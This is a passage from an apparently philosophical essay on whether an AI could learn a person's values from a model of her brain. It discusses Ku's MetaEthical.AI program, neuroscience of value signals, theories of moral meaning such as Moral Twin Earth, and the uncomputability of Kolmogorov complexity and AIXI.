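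About a quarter of offer value cells fire less as an offer improves, so an analyst can't assume that more activity means more value. To find out whether a given neuron fires more or less as value rises, the analyst has to compare its activity with the animal's choices and assume that the animal generally chooses what it wants. These recordings therefore don't rule out the reversed account of Anna either, in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want.

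### The case against value neurons

Hayden and Niv doubt that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represent value itself, though they don't deny that the neurons' activity correlates with it. An animal pays more attention to a better reward, is more aroused by it and moves more vigorously to get it, and any of these changes could drive the activity. The problem is hard to avoid because experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with their estimate of value.

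The neurons may also represent which option is present. Suppose an experiment has three options and a neuron fires at a different, arbitrary rate for each. Of the six possible orders for the three rates, one rises steadily with value and another falls steadily, so a third of such neurons would look like value neurons by chance. This worry is serious for experiments with only a few options, but less so for the juice experiments, which vary both flavor and quantity. An arbitrary code for each offer would rarely produce a straight line across many quantities.

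Wolfram Schultz's *OFC reward preference* summarizes a 1999 experiment in which a neuron responded strongly to a piece of apple when the alternative was cereal, which the monkey liked less. When the alternative was a raisin, which the monkey liked more, the neuron responded to the raisin and no longer to the apple. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai interpret this as range adaptation. Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to say that the neuron represents a relative preference, in which case the comparison has already happened and the neuron can't be an input to it. They add that when monkeys see two options in turn, neural responses to the second tend to reflect the difference between the two values.

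However, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons that tracked the value of apple juice the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Hayden and Niv acknowledge such results but say that most findings support the opposite conclusion.

They propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value in a common currency, their response to two 0.1-milliliter offers of juice presented together should resemble their response to a single 0.2-milliliter offer, even if the animal has never seen that combination before. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this. The experiment would be informative, but a negative result might be hard to interpret, since a monkey could value the second drop less than the first.

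The critics' deepest objection is that value and preference may be impossible to tell apart. Training that directs someone's attention to a snack can make that person choose it more often, and change activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, although the snack is no better. Either the training changed the snack's value, or the neurons track preference rather than value, and we have no independent measure to tell which. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* offers the partial reply that recordings can distinguish a change in the value signals from a bias that enters later, when the brain makes its decision. This reply works only if we already accept that the earlier signals represent value.

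This objection matters less to Ku than to an economist. Ku needs states that play the role of preferences in Anna's decisions, and a neuron that tracks preference would be enough. Ku also doesn't need the brain to have a special region for value, because a utility function can be part of the best description of a brain without being a physical part of it.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv argue that people often choose without assigning values to the options at all, which is more awkward for Ku. Someone choosing between an orange and a car usually knows which one they need, without working out what either is worth. When options are harder to compare, people tend to compare all of them on one feature, then the next, instead of adding up everything about one option first.

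Suppose Anna is choosing an apartment and prefers whichever of two apartments is better on most counts.

| | Price | Size | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment X | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Apartment Y | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Apartment Z | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose Anna chooses between two homes by picking the one that is better on at least two of price, size and neighborhood. X beats Y on price and size, Y beats Z on price and neighborhood, and Z beats X on size and neighborhood. Her rule is sensible, but no utility function describes her choices, because she picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Ku's program would have to describe her as having a utility function and making a mistake in at least one of the three comparisons, although nothing in her rule identifies which one is mistaken.

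A system can also contain a signal that correlates with value without computing value. When honeybees need a new home, scouts inspect sites that differ in about 20 features that matter. Each scout checks only three or four of these features, and badly, before reporting back. The reports correlate weakly with the quality of the site, and the swarm settles on a site because enthusiasm for it spreads. Hayden and Niv point out that some theories of how neurons reach a decision closely resemble this process.

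Some researchers suggest that brains may learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In an *actor-critic* model, one component (the critic) predicts how well things will go in a given situation. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the other component (the actor) becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies to choose them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor always chooses a best action, but its tendencies no longer reflect that 2 drops are better than 1, or that the last two actions are equally good. An analyst therefore couldn't use them to rank the options by value.

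An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn which option to choose rather than how valuable each option is. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win them a reward, and separately which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. That makes little sense if they had learned the options' values, but more sense if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one" within each pair.

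Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to. Their evidence is therefore compatible with the juice experiments, in which monkeys repeatedly choose between quantities that are hard to compare. It counts mainly against the claim that one value variable drives all choice. Padoa-Schioppa holds a view close to that claim. *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020) reports his suggestion that the circuit his team studied underlies every choice based on subjective preferences, including choices of careers, spouses and political candidates. The juice experiments don't come close to establishing this.

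### One scale without one currency

Defenders of a common currency have responded by complicating the hypothesis. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* distinguishes currencies used in deciding from those used in learning. On this view, past rewards might form a habit even if the person doesn't use value when acting on it. The essay also distinguishes a currency for comparing options from one at a "meta-level", and the mechanisms that cognitive scientists propose from the representations that economists use.

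These distinctions answer some of the objections, but they also weaken the hypothesis. If the brain uses one currency to learn and another to decide, the two might imply different values for Anna. Ku can still use a utility function to represent Anna's preferences even if no mechanism in her brain computes it. But her preferences must then be consistent enough, and the apartment example gives reason to doubt that they are.

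Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, agree that the brain doesn't store values, but they think the orbitofrontal cortex constructs them. Some part of the brain has to produce value from features it can detect, such as the taste and healthiness of a food, because value itself isn't a feature of the outside world. They simulated a network with one layer of neurons for features and another that combined them. In versions whose total activity rose with value, as it does in human brain scans, only about half of the individual neurons had a positive correlation with value. Recordings from monkeys showed a similar proportion, 53.8 percent. So a real value signal could coexist with the mixture of responses that Hayden and Niv find suspicious. When the researchers damaged a version of the network that could compare options, it produced intransitive preferences,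 as in the patients.

*The Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Rolls, 2025) takes a position between the two camps. It holds that the region puts different kinds of reward on one scale but never converts them into a single currency. If Anna is cold and hungry, her brain would represent the value of warmth and the value of food with comparable strength, so she could choose either, but it would not convert them into units of some general good. Areas beyond the orbitofrontal cortex would then make the choice. This view gives Ku most of what the theory needs, since a utility function requires only that Anna be able to trade warmth against food, not that she have a neuron that responds to both in the same way.

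Rolls also describes several routes from reward to behavior, including reflexes, habits, goal-directed actions, and reasoning in language. Habits can persist for several trials after a reward has lost its value. So even a theory that gives the orbitofrontal cortex a central role doesn't attribute all behavior to that region's value signals.

### Maps and gambles

In *A cognitive map for value-guided choice in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Veselic, Muller and colleagues (2025) studied a neighboring region in macaques. When an animal explores a room, certain neurons fire at regularly spaced points, as if marking a grid on the floor. The researchers found a similar grid-like pattern when the monkeys made choices, but over an abstract space of values instead of a physical space. The pattern appeared in two datasets, both in individual neurons' activity and in the rhythm of the region as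 a whole.

Neurons in the region also tracked the value of the chosen option, so the study doesn't show that the brain lacks a value signal. But the brain may compare options partly by their positions on a map, rather than only by the size of their values. An analyst who looked only for neurons that fire more for better options would miss this part.

*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) tests whether neurons meet one of the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive utility functions. The *continuity axiom* requires that, when an agent ranks three options from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For Anna, that would be a gamble on beef that she likes exactly as much as guaranteed lentils.

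The researchers found such points of indifference for two macaques. They then recorded from the amygdala, a region important for emotion, while the monkeys saw cues for different probabilities and amounts of reward without having to choose. The neurons responded equally to cues between which the monkey was indifferent. This is impressive because the cues were different and only their value to that monkey was the same. It also suggests that the neurons weren't merely reflecting a choice in progress.

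But continuity is only one of the conditions. Another, the *independence axiom*, requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble not change which of them is better. It is the condition that lets us calculate a gamble's value by multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results. Many people violate it in the Allais paradox. An animal's neurons could therefore satisfy continuity even if its choices under risk don't maximize expected utility.

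### From choosing to valuing on reflection

Even if future experiments answered all of Hayden and Niv's objections and found a single variable behind everything Anna chooses, Ku would not want an AI to maximize it. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains that "subjective value" in economics refers to what someone chooses rather than to conscious pleasure. It doesn't refer to what they approve of either. Frankfurt's unwilling addict chooses the drug, so by definition the drug has the higher subjective value for him at that moment, even though he wishes it didn't.

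Value signals also change in ways that reflective values shouldn't. In the experiment with bundles of drinks, 82 of the 98 chosen-value neurons changed their responses as the monkeys had their fill of a drink. This helps an animal decide what to drink next. But if Anna thinks eating cattle is wrong, she presumably doesn't think it becomes less wrong when she is hungry. An AI that took its utilities from her neurons before dinner would serve different values from one that took them afterwards.

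Averaging over many occasions would remove the effect of hunger but keep any desire that Anna constantly has and constantly regrets. For example, if Pessiglione and Daunizeau's network combines how tasty a dish is with how healthy it is, Anna's concern for her health becomes one more input with a certain weight. She may think she ought to give her health more weight, but the final value reflects only the weight she actually gives it, not her objection to that weight.

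The brain imaging studies of moral choices have the same limitation. Someone who trades the number of lives at risk against the chance of a rescue is making a first-order choice, even though the subject is moral. To learn about higher-order values, an experimenter would have to ask people whether they endorse the trade-off they just made, and look for brain activity that correlates with the endorsement rather than the choice when the two conflict.

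Rolls proposes something closer to what Ku needs, a system of higher-order thoughts, expressed in language-like form, that corrects mistakes in lower-order ones. If such a system exists, it might be where Anna notices that she treats cattle and dogs differently and decides that this is unacceptable. But Rolls introduces it to explain how people correct multi-step reasoning and why they are conscious of it, and correcting a plan for getting beef is different from judging that one shouldn't want beef. The juice experiments succeeded because monkeys could reveal a trade-off hundreds of times in an afternoon. A person may revise a basic value only a few times in her life, so an experimenter would have far less behavior to compare with her neural activity.

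## Can a model of the speaker's mind fix what moral words mean?

Suppose neuroscientists found the brain state in which Anna judges that she ought not to want beef. They would know what causes the state and what it causes. An AI designed to act on her judgment would also need to know what the judgment is about. Part of it has to be about cattle, not just the look of cattle or the sound of the word "cattle". Another part, her "ought", has to refer to some standard, perhaps her own deepest principles, the opinion of her neighbors or the commands of a god.

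Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or thought have the meaning it has. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, use a simple example to show why this matters. If an AI system prints "Lucie is high risk", the English spelling doesn't guarantee that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Something about the system or its use has to give it that meaning, and the same is true of a pattern of firing neurons, which doesn't have English spelling to suggest a meaning.

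### Building meanings out of sensations

After Ku's program identifies which of Anna's brain states function as beliefs and desires, it assigns them contents, starting with sense data. Sense data are the brain's most immediate responses to the senses, such as Anna's state when she smells something meaty. On Ku's theory, such a state refers only to its own occurrence, so it means roughly "this is happening".

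The program builds all other contents from these using logic and causal structure. Logic provides "this smell and this warmth" and "not this smell". Causal structure provides "whatever is causing this smell and this warmth", which can refer to a bowl of soup.

In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku says that a brain refers to outside things only if it reasons in a way that the richer content explains better than the simpler one. Suppose Anna is 90 percent sure of feeling warmth when she smells soup, and only 10 percent sure when she doesn't. She leans over a bowl of soup, smells it, and then pinches her nose. If her brain tracked only the association, her credence in warmth would fall to 10 percent, but if it represents a common cause, her credence stays at 90 percent, because pinching her nose doesn't change the soup. An analyst with a causal model of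 her brain could run many such tests. If she passes them, "the cause of this smell and this warmth" describes her thinking better than "this smell" does.

Ku applies the same account to desires. If Anna wants the thing that causes the smell and the warmth, an AI that produced those sensations with an electrode would not give her what she wants.

This is plausible for soup, but Anna also has thoughts about promises and fairness. In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to construct the concepts of science from elementary experiences, using logic and remembered similarities, and most philosophers think he failed even to construct physical objects. Ku can also use causal structure, which makes physical objects much easier to define. But a promise involves other people's intentions and a good deal of social custom. A definition of "promise" in terms of the causes of Anna's sensations would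 be extremely long, if one exists.

### Hearts and kidneys

"Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well apply to exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning. Ku explains the difference by their *intensions*. An intension is a function that takes a possible world and returns whatever the term refers to in that world. In a world where cattle have hearts but clean their blood with some organ other than a kidney, only the first term would apply to cattle.

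| | "Creature with a heart" | "Creature with a kidney" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | People, dogs, cattle | People, dogs, cattle |
| Imagined world | People, dogs, cattle | People, dogs |

The two functions agree about the actual world and disagree about the imagined one, so they are different functions.

What a term refers to depends partly on the outside world, but on Ku's view its intension depends only on what is in the speaker's head. This makes intensions useful for explaining behavior. If the cook secretly replaces the soup with a perfect imitation, "the beef soup in front of me" no longer refers to anything, but Anna picks up her spoon as before. Ku says that explaining her movements by what her thoughts refer to would be like "spooky action at a distance". The program uses intensions to describe Anna's thinking, then uses its model of the world to determine what her thoughts refer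 to.

Ku calls this approach neo-descriptivist, because the speaker has something like a description in mind and the word refers to whatever fits it. On the rival *causal theory of reference*, a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection with people's use of it, even if they would describe it wrongly. Putnam supported this theory by imagining a planet called Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have described "water" the same way, but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

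Ku can accommodate this case with a description such as "the liquid that actually fills the lakes around here", which fits different liquids on the two planets. The description also distinguishes discovering that our lakes contain XYZ from supposing that they had contained it, which are easy to confuse. If chemists discovered that our lakes had contained XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ. But given that our lakes contain H₂O, if they *had* contained XYZ instead, they would have contained something other than water.

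### Two identical thermostats

The commenter who compared a brain to a thermostat doubted that facts inside the head could determine what a desire is about. Two thermostats can have identical springs that respond to cold, while one turns on a heater and the other turns on an air conditioner. In the same room they would work against each other, and in that sense their goals conflict, but nobody could discover this by examining the springs. The commenter concluded that what a desire is about depends on the brain and its surroundings together.

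Ku took this for a version of the causal theory, but the commenter denied it and claimed to be more of a descriptivist. Ku had answered that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. If so, both thermostats have the same goal, which concerns the state of the spring, and the one connected to the air conditioner is just very bad at achieving it.

That sounds odd, but a person's brain, unlike a thermostat, contains a model of what its own signals do, and this helps Ku's case. If a surgeon crossed the nerves to Anna's arms and she tried to raise her left hand, she would be astonished to see the right one go up. We would say that she wanted to raise her left hand and failed, and her brain would contain the evidence for this.

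The reply works less well for moral words. Anna finds out quickly if she is wrong about which hand she is raising, but nothing similar happens if she misapplies "ought". Rightness also has no smell or temperature, so the program can't define it as the cause of a particular sensation and has to describe it some other way.

### Defining "right" by its role

According to Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, moral words get their meanings from their place in folk morality, the network of ordinary people's beliefs about right and wrong (Jackson and Pettit 2023, *Moral Functionalism*). Some of these beliefs connect moral words with plain facts ("needless cruelty is wrong"). Others connect them with each other ("no action is both right and wrong") or with behavior ("people who believe that an action is wrong tend to avoid it").

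To turn this network into a definition, write all of folk morality as one long sentence and replace each moral word with a variable. If "right" becomes *x*₁ and "wrong" becomes *x*₂, the examples now read "needless cruelty has *x*₂", "no action has both *x*₁ and *x*₂", and "people who believe that an action has *x*₂ tend to avoid it". Let *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) stand for the whole sentence. Then

*y* is right if and only if there are properties *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is true and *y* has *x*₁.

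The definition contains no moral words. Lewis had used the same technique to define mental states by their roles, and a computer could in principle work with either definition.

Jackson and Pettit's main argument for moral functionalism is that it explains how people argue about ethical theories. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that we should always maximize total happiness, object that it would sometimes let us punish the innocent, that it wrongly requires us to do whatever is best, however demanding, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern the three kinds of belief. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer them all, there would be nothing left to argue about.

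For Jackson and Pettit, moral words get their meanings from *mature* folk morality rather than current opinion. Mature folk morality is the theory people would reach after removing inconsistencies and giving up the attitudes they came to reject. This resembles Ku's idealization, but Jackson and Pettit hope for one theory that everyone shares, while Ku starts from the standards in each person's brain.

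Ku's theory also descends from Lewis's account of value. In *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989), Lewis proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He points out that this leaves several questions open, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, which is close to Ku's higher-order values. Ku's answer to who "we" are is more individual, since the program applies each person's own standards to that person and only then combines the results.

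### Humans, Martians and the word "good"

The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a moral version of Twin Earth to show that theories of this kind get moral disagreement wrong. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) describes a variant in which ideal reflection would lead all humans to the same consequentialist theory, which judges actions by their results. Martians also use moral words to praise, blame and decide what to do, but ideal reflection would lead them to a deontological theory, on which some actions are wrong whatever good they do.

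Suppose a human says that it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Martian says that it isn't. Richard Boyd, one of Horgan and Timmons's targets, had extended the causal theory to moral words. On his view, "good" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word, so that over time what they say about goodness tends to become approximately true of that property. Different properties regulate the human and Martian words, so both speakers are telling the truth about different things, like people from Earth and Twin Earth talking about "water".

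This is the right result for water. Once the travelers learn chemistry, they will see they have nothing to argue about. But Horgan and Timmons think humans and Martians who met would translate each other's moral words and go on arguing. Horgan and Timmons call it chauvinism to build human standards into the meaning of "good", just as it would be chauvinism to define pain as a state of human neurons and so deny that a silicon Martian could feel it.

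They think their opponents have no easy solution. If a definition includes a particular moral theory, the disagreement disappears. If it includes only what everyone accepts, such as "if an action is wrong, one ought not to do it" or "right actions contribute to human flourishing", it fits too many theories to determine what the words refer to.

The problem also arises on Earth. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam's account of a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick. Nozick held that government spending on welfare was morally impermissible and that even public schools were wrong. Putnam thought Nozick's premises lacked support, and Nozick thought Putnam was insensitive to individual rights. Both knew the facts and had thought hard about their views, so more reflection seems unlikely to have led them to agree. But hardly anyone would say they were talking about different subjects.

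### What Ku and Yudkowsky would have to say

Ku avoids the indeterminacy by letting each person's higher-order standards determine what that person ought to do. If those standards also fix what "ought" refers to, the human and the Martian don't contradict each other, and perhaps Putnam and Nozick didn't either. An AI might still find a compromise between Putnam and Nozick, as it might for two people who wanted different dinners, but it would have no mistake to correct in either man's view.

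Ku could point out that each of these speakers uses "ought" for what his own standards support, just as everyone uses "I" for himself. This shared use explains why translating the Martian word as "ought" is natural. It doesn't explain the disagreement, because Anna can say "I am hungry" and her sister can say "I am not" without disagreeing.

Yudkowsky's rigid reading of "should" has the same consequence for the Martian, whose word names a different computation. He accepts this for sufficiently alien minds. He thinks a machine that maximizes paperclips and one that maximizes pencils have nothing to disagree about. But he warns against saying this of other people. Even a psychopath shares our moral framework if he would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that made him care about others.

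According to *The Meaning of Right*, two people who argue about morality are comparing their approximations of what each would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. If they argue about abortion and would eventually reach the same conclusion, at least one of them is mistaken now. If they would reach different conclusions because their basic standards differ, both are mistaken in thinking they mean the same thing by "wrong". This allows for plenty of real moral disagreement, but it also means people can't be sure whether a given disagreement is real, which is hard to accept about Putnam and Nozick's.

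### Disagreement without contradiction

Some philosophers accept that the human and the Martian don't disagree, a reply that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that our intuitions about the case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons reply to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. They regard such intuitions as fallible evidence about meaning, in the way that a speaker's sense of what sounds grammatical is evidence about grammar. That seems reasonable, but people have much less practice judging imagined cases like this one than judging sentences.

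Jackson and Pettit concede more. They hope that people will converge, but admit that several incompatible versions of mature folk morality might survive, in which case some moral disputes would be partly or wholly verbal. They also argue that every theory faces this possibility, since only investigation can show whether two speakers mean the same thing. For example, we would need evidence that the Croatian "moralno dobro" means exactly what "morally good" means in English. This is a good answer to the charge that functionalism has a special problem, but Horgan and Timmons would say that our reaction to the Martians should count as evidence in that investigation.

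A more promising reply questions the step from disagreement to shared meaning. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary and a cannibal who both use a word for "good" but apply it to very different people. Hare thought that they really disagree and so must mean the same thing by the word. Since they agree about so little else, he concluded that it expresses an attitude. *Disagreement and the Semantics* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) examines arguments that infer shared meaning from real disagreement. If people can disagree by having conflicting attitudes or plans, that inference fails. The human wants to push one person in front of a train to save five, the Martian wants to stop the human, and they can't both succeed. Ku could say that we notice this conflict even though their words refer to different standards.

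Experiments give this reply some support. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics*, Knobe (2018) reports work with Justin Khoo on whether people think moral disagreement requires *exclusionary* claims, at least one of which must be incorrect. In one example, an American says that what a man called Dylan did is wrong, and someone from a very different culture says that it isn't. Khoo and Knobe found cases in which people tended to say that two such speakers disagree, but not that one of them must be mistaken. Finlay (2017) notes that relativists now use such evidence to argue that the burden of explanation falls on their opponents.

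These results weaken Horgan and Timmons's argument, since they show that we can think two people disagree without thinking that one of them is wrong. They don't show that Ku is right about what "ought" refers to. Hare's view that moral words express attitudes would also explain the results, and some participants may just have been reluctant to call another culture mistaken.

The reply also leaves a practical question open. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is right and everything about what is "right" in the local sense, but still has to decide which to consult. Ku could tell Anna to consult her own standards, and she probably would. But if that is meant as advice about what she *ought* to do, it already uses her sense of "ought" and not the local one.

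### Finding out what a speaker's "ought" refers to

An analyst with a complete causal model of Anna could at least discover what controls her use of "ought". The analyst could remove her principle about like cases from the model and see whether she still says that she ought to give up beef, then restore the principle and change only her beliefs about her neighbors' opinions. If her verdict changed in the first test but not in the second, her higher-order values would govern how she uses the word.

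But a word needn't refer to whatever governs how someone uses it. A detective's training governs whom she calls "the murderer", but she means the person who did the killing, not the person her training leads her to accuse, and her training may lead her to the wrong man. Moral realists would say that Anna's standards similarly guide her judgments about what she ought to do, but that those judgments aren't about her standards, which may lead her to the wrong judgments.

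Questions like the two about water may help distinguish these possibilities. The table compares Ku's theory, on a rigid reading like Yudkowsky's, with the view that Anna's "right" refers to a standard independent of her values.

| Question for Anna | Her own actual standards | An independent standard |
|---|---|---|
| If you had grown up with standards that approved of slavery, would slavery have been right? | No | No |
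| If you discovered that your own deepest standards approve of slavery, would you conclude that it is right? | Yes | Not necessarily |

People usually ask the first question, but only the second can separate the theories. Many people would probably answer it by saying the discovery showed that something was wrong with their standards. Ku could reply that this reaction reveals a deeper standard, so the supposed discovery was false. That may sometimes be true. But if the analyst counts every such answer as evidence of a deeper standard, no answer could count against the theory. For a fair test, the analyst would have to identify Anna's deepest standards from her brain before asking her.

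Anna may also be bad at predicting what she would conclude. With Ku's causal model, the analyst could simulate the discovery instead of asking her to imagine it. If the simulated Anna accepted slavery as right, this would be evidence about what her word means. Whether a theory of meaning can justify an ethical conclusion is a separate question, which *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology* (Hambly and Yeo, 2025) examines.

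Experiments on ordinary speakers could provide weaker evidence of the same kind without a brain model, but the example about Dylan isn't well suited to this. Its speakers come from different cultures, so people who think neither is mistaken might be judging each by his culture's standards or by his own. Ku's theory requires that they use each speaker's own standards. A better experiment would describe two people from the same culture who know the same facts but have different basic standards, as Putnam and Nozick seem to have had, and ask whether at least one of them must be wrong. If most people said yes, they would probably be using "wrong" for something other than what each speaker's higher-order values support.

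## What can a program that cannot be run establish?

Ku's program will never report what Anna ought to value, because nobody has a causal model of her brain and no computer could search through all the possible descriptions of it. Soon after Ku published the code in 2019, a reader predicted that some of its functions would require calculations that nobody knows how to do. Ku asked for an example, and said the only uncomputable step Ku knew of was finding Kolmogorov complexity, which Ku thought some finite approximation could replace. Ku thought everything else should be computable, though the amount of computation might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

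Suppose Anna could receive only one of two possible inputs each second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so covering every way her year could go would take about 10^9,500,000 simulations, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But a finite calculation has a definite answer even if nobody will ever finish it, so the amount of computation alone doesn't make Ku's theory vague.

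### Why no program can find the shortest description

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a short proof that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose a program could find the complexity of any string. A programmer could use it to check one string after another until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and then print that string. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or less. If the instructions for measuring complexity and searching take 10,000 bits, and writing in the number one million takes another 41, the whole program is 10,041 bits long. It therefore prints a string that no program of a million bits or less can print, which is a contradiction. If the instructions were longer, the programmer could choose a number larger than a million, since doubling the number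 adds only two bits to the program.

The proof applies to computers of any speed, with any amount of memory. Ku's assumption of unlimited computing power therefore doesn't help, unless it means a machine that can compute things no ordinary computer could in any amount of time. The definition still makes sense, because every string has a shortest program whether or not anyone can identify it.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes how to estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The computer starts with the length of a program that contains the string and prints it. It then runs all the shorter programs for a limited number of steps and checks whether any of them print the string. As it allows more steps, the estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches the true value. But nobody can tell when this has happened, because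 a shorter program that is still running may later print the string and stop.

For example, ordinary compression software can't shorten the first million binary digits of π, so it would report a length of about a million bits. The search would eventually find a short program that calculates them, but until then it would give no sign that the estimate was almost a million bits too high. A computer can't approach the answer from below either. According to *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), no program can compute a lower bound that keeps growing with the string's complexity.

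This matters when Ku's program compares two decision algorithms. Suppose that after a century of searching, the best compression of Anna's brain is 700 million bits using an algorithm on which she likes beef, and 720 million using one on which she merely orders it out of habit. The first algorithm is ahead, but a program that would put the second ahead may still be running. Ku could make the comparison computable by stopping every program after a trillion steps, but a different limit might reverse the result, so Ku would need a reason to prefer one limit to another.

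The choice of programming language can also reverse the result. If each of two languages can run the other's programs using a 300-bit interpreter, the length of any description differs by at most 300 bits between them.

| | Anna likes beef | Anna has a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 1,000 bits | 1,100 bits |
| Language 2 | 1,250 bits | 1,050 bits |

Switching languages changed each length by less than 300 bits but reversed which explanation was shorter. The order is certain to stay the same only if the lengths differ by more than 600 bits. Some of the most important differences are much smaller, since reversing all of Anna's likes and dislikes adds only a few symbols.

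### What happened to AIXI

Ku's model for the project, AIXI, also depends on Kolmogorov complexity. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and gives each a prior probability that halves with every additional bit in its shortest description. It updates these probabilities on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is harder to compute than Kolmogorov complexity. A program can produce estimates of Kolmogorov complexity that eventually settle on the right answer, but in general no program can do this for AIXI's choices, partly because it is so hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter think an ideal that no program can approach would be useless as a guide to research. They solve the problem by changing how AIXI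 calculates expected reward and accepting actions that are almost optimal.

Ku's program may have one advantage over AIXI. If it has only finitely many decision algorithms to compare, its estimates of their lengths will eventually stop changing, and so will its choice. But settling for an almost optimal result is much riskier in Ku's program, because a decision algorithm that scores almost as well as the best one may attribute quite different values to Anna. In AIXI, an almost optimal action loses very little reward.

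A companion paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), shows that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the programming language that defines its prior probabilities. The paper constructs a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI obey almost any rule of behavior. This prior gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as AIXI follows the rule, but never rewards AIXI again after a single deviation.

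Suppose AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it gives this environment a probability of 91 percent. Deviating from the rule is then worth at most 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. If following the rule is worth 0.33, AIXI will always follow it and so never discover that the punishment isn't real. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the rule is a method that correctly predicts only every third bit in a sequence. AIXI sticks to it, although random guessing would get half the bits right.

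Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy meets one of the standards of optimality that AIXI's supporters had cited in its favor. With a suitable choice of language, even doing nothing can get almost the highest score on a measure of general intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, which depends on the choice of language, although it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

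Leike and Hutter accept the objection that these languages are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short interpreter in some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference language. Making AIXI explore more helps, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes. Making AIXI computable doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that prevents even AIXItl, a version with limited computing time, from taking any action.

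A bad choice of language can permanently bias Ku's program. When a program only has to predict a sequence, changing the language adds only a limited number of mistakes, because new data keep correcting the predictions. Ku's program starts with a complete causal model of Anna's brain and receives no new data. If two accounts of her fit that model equally well, nothing later will remove an advantage that the language gives one of them.

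The history of AIXI is also a good argument for Ku's approach. Leike and Hutter could prove that AIXI fails in these ways only because Hutter had defined it exactly. A vague description of an ideal agent would have been much harder to refute.

### What working code shows

Writing a theory as code forces its author to specify every step. Early on, Ku often started on a component that seemed straightforward and found that it needed more philosophical work. Later the gaps were mostly technical, and eventually Ku stopped finding any. Code also shows whether the parts fit together, such as whether a function that needs a decision algorithm receives one. Critics can see the theory's assumptions by looking up exactly what the program takes as inputs, and they can replace one function without rewriting the others.

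Automated tests run a function on an example and compare the result with what the programmer expected. Ku estimated that about 42 percent of the functions had such a test, and admitted that these were generally the easier ones, with simpler test cases. The tests had uncovered mostly minor bugs, and Ku expected any bugs left in the untested functions to be fairly minor too.

This may have been too optimistic. Ku's social welfare function couldn't rank gambles, a serious flaw that a reader found by thinking about an English summary. A working AI would have run into it at its first uncertain decision. Small experiments might reveal similar problems. A brain of three on-off neurons has eight states, and there are only 256 ways to assign those to two decision states, so a laptop could try them all. With a time limit on the search for short programs, someone could check whether Ku's criteria select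 a sensible description of a very simple agent.

But even a program that passes all its tests can answer the wrong question. Here is a short one in the programming language Python:

```python
def right(action, person):
    return person[action] > 0

anna   = {"rescue a child": 9, "sell a slave": -10}
trader = {"rescue a child": 6, "sell a slave": 8}

right("rescue a child", anna)     # True
right("sell a slave", anna)       # False
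right("sell a slave", trader)     # True
```

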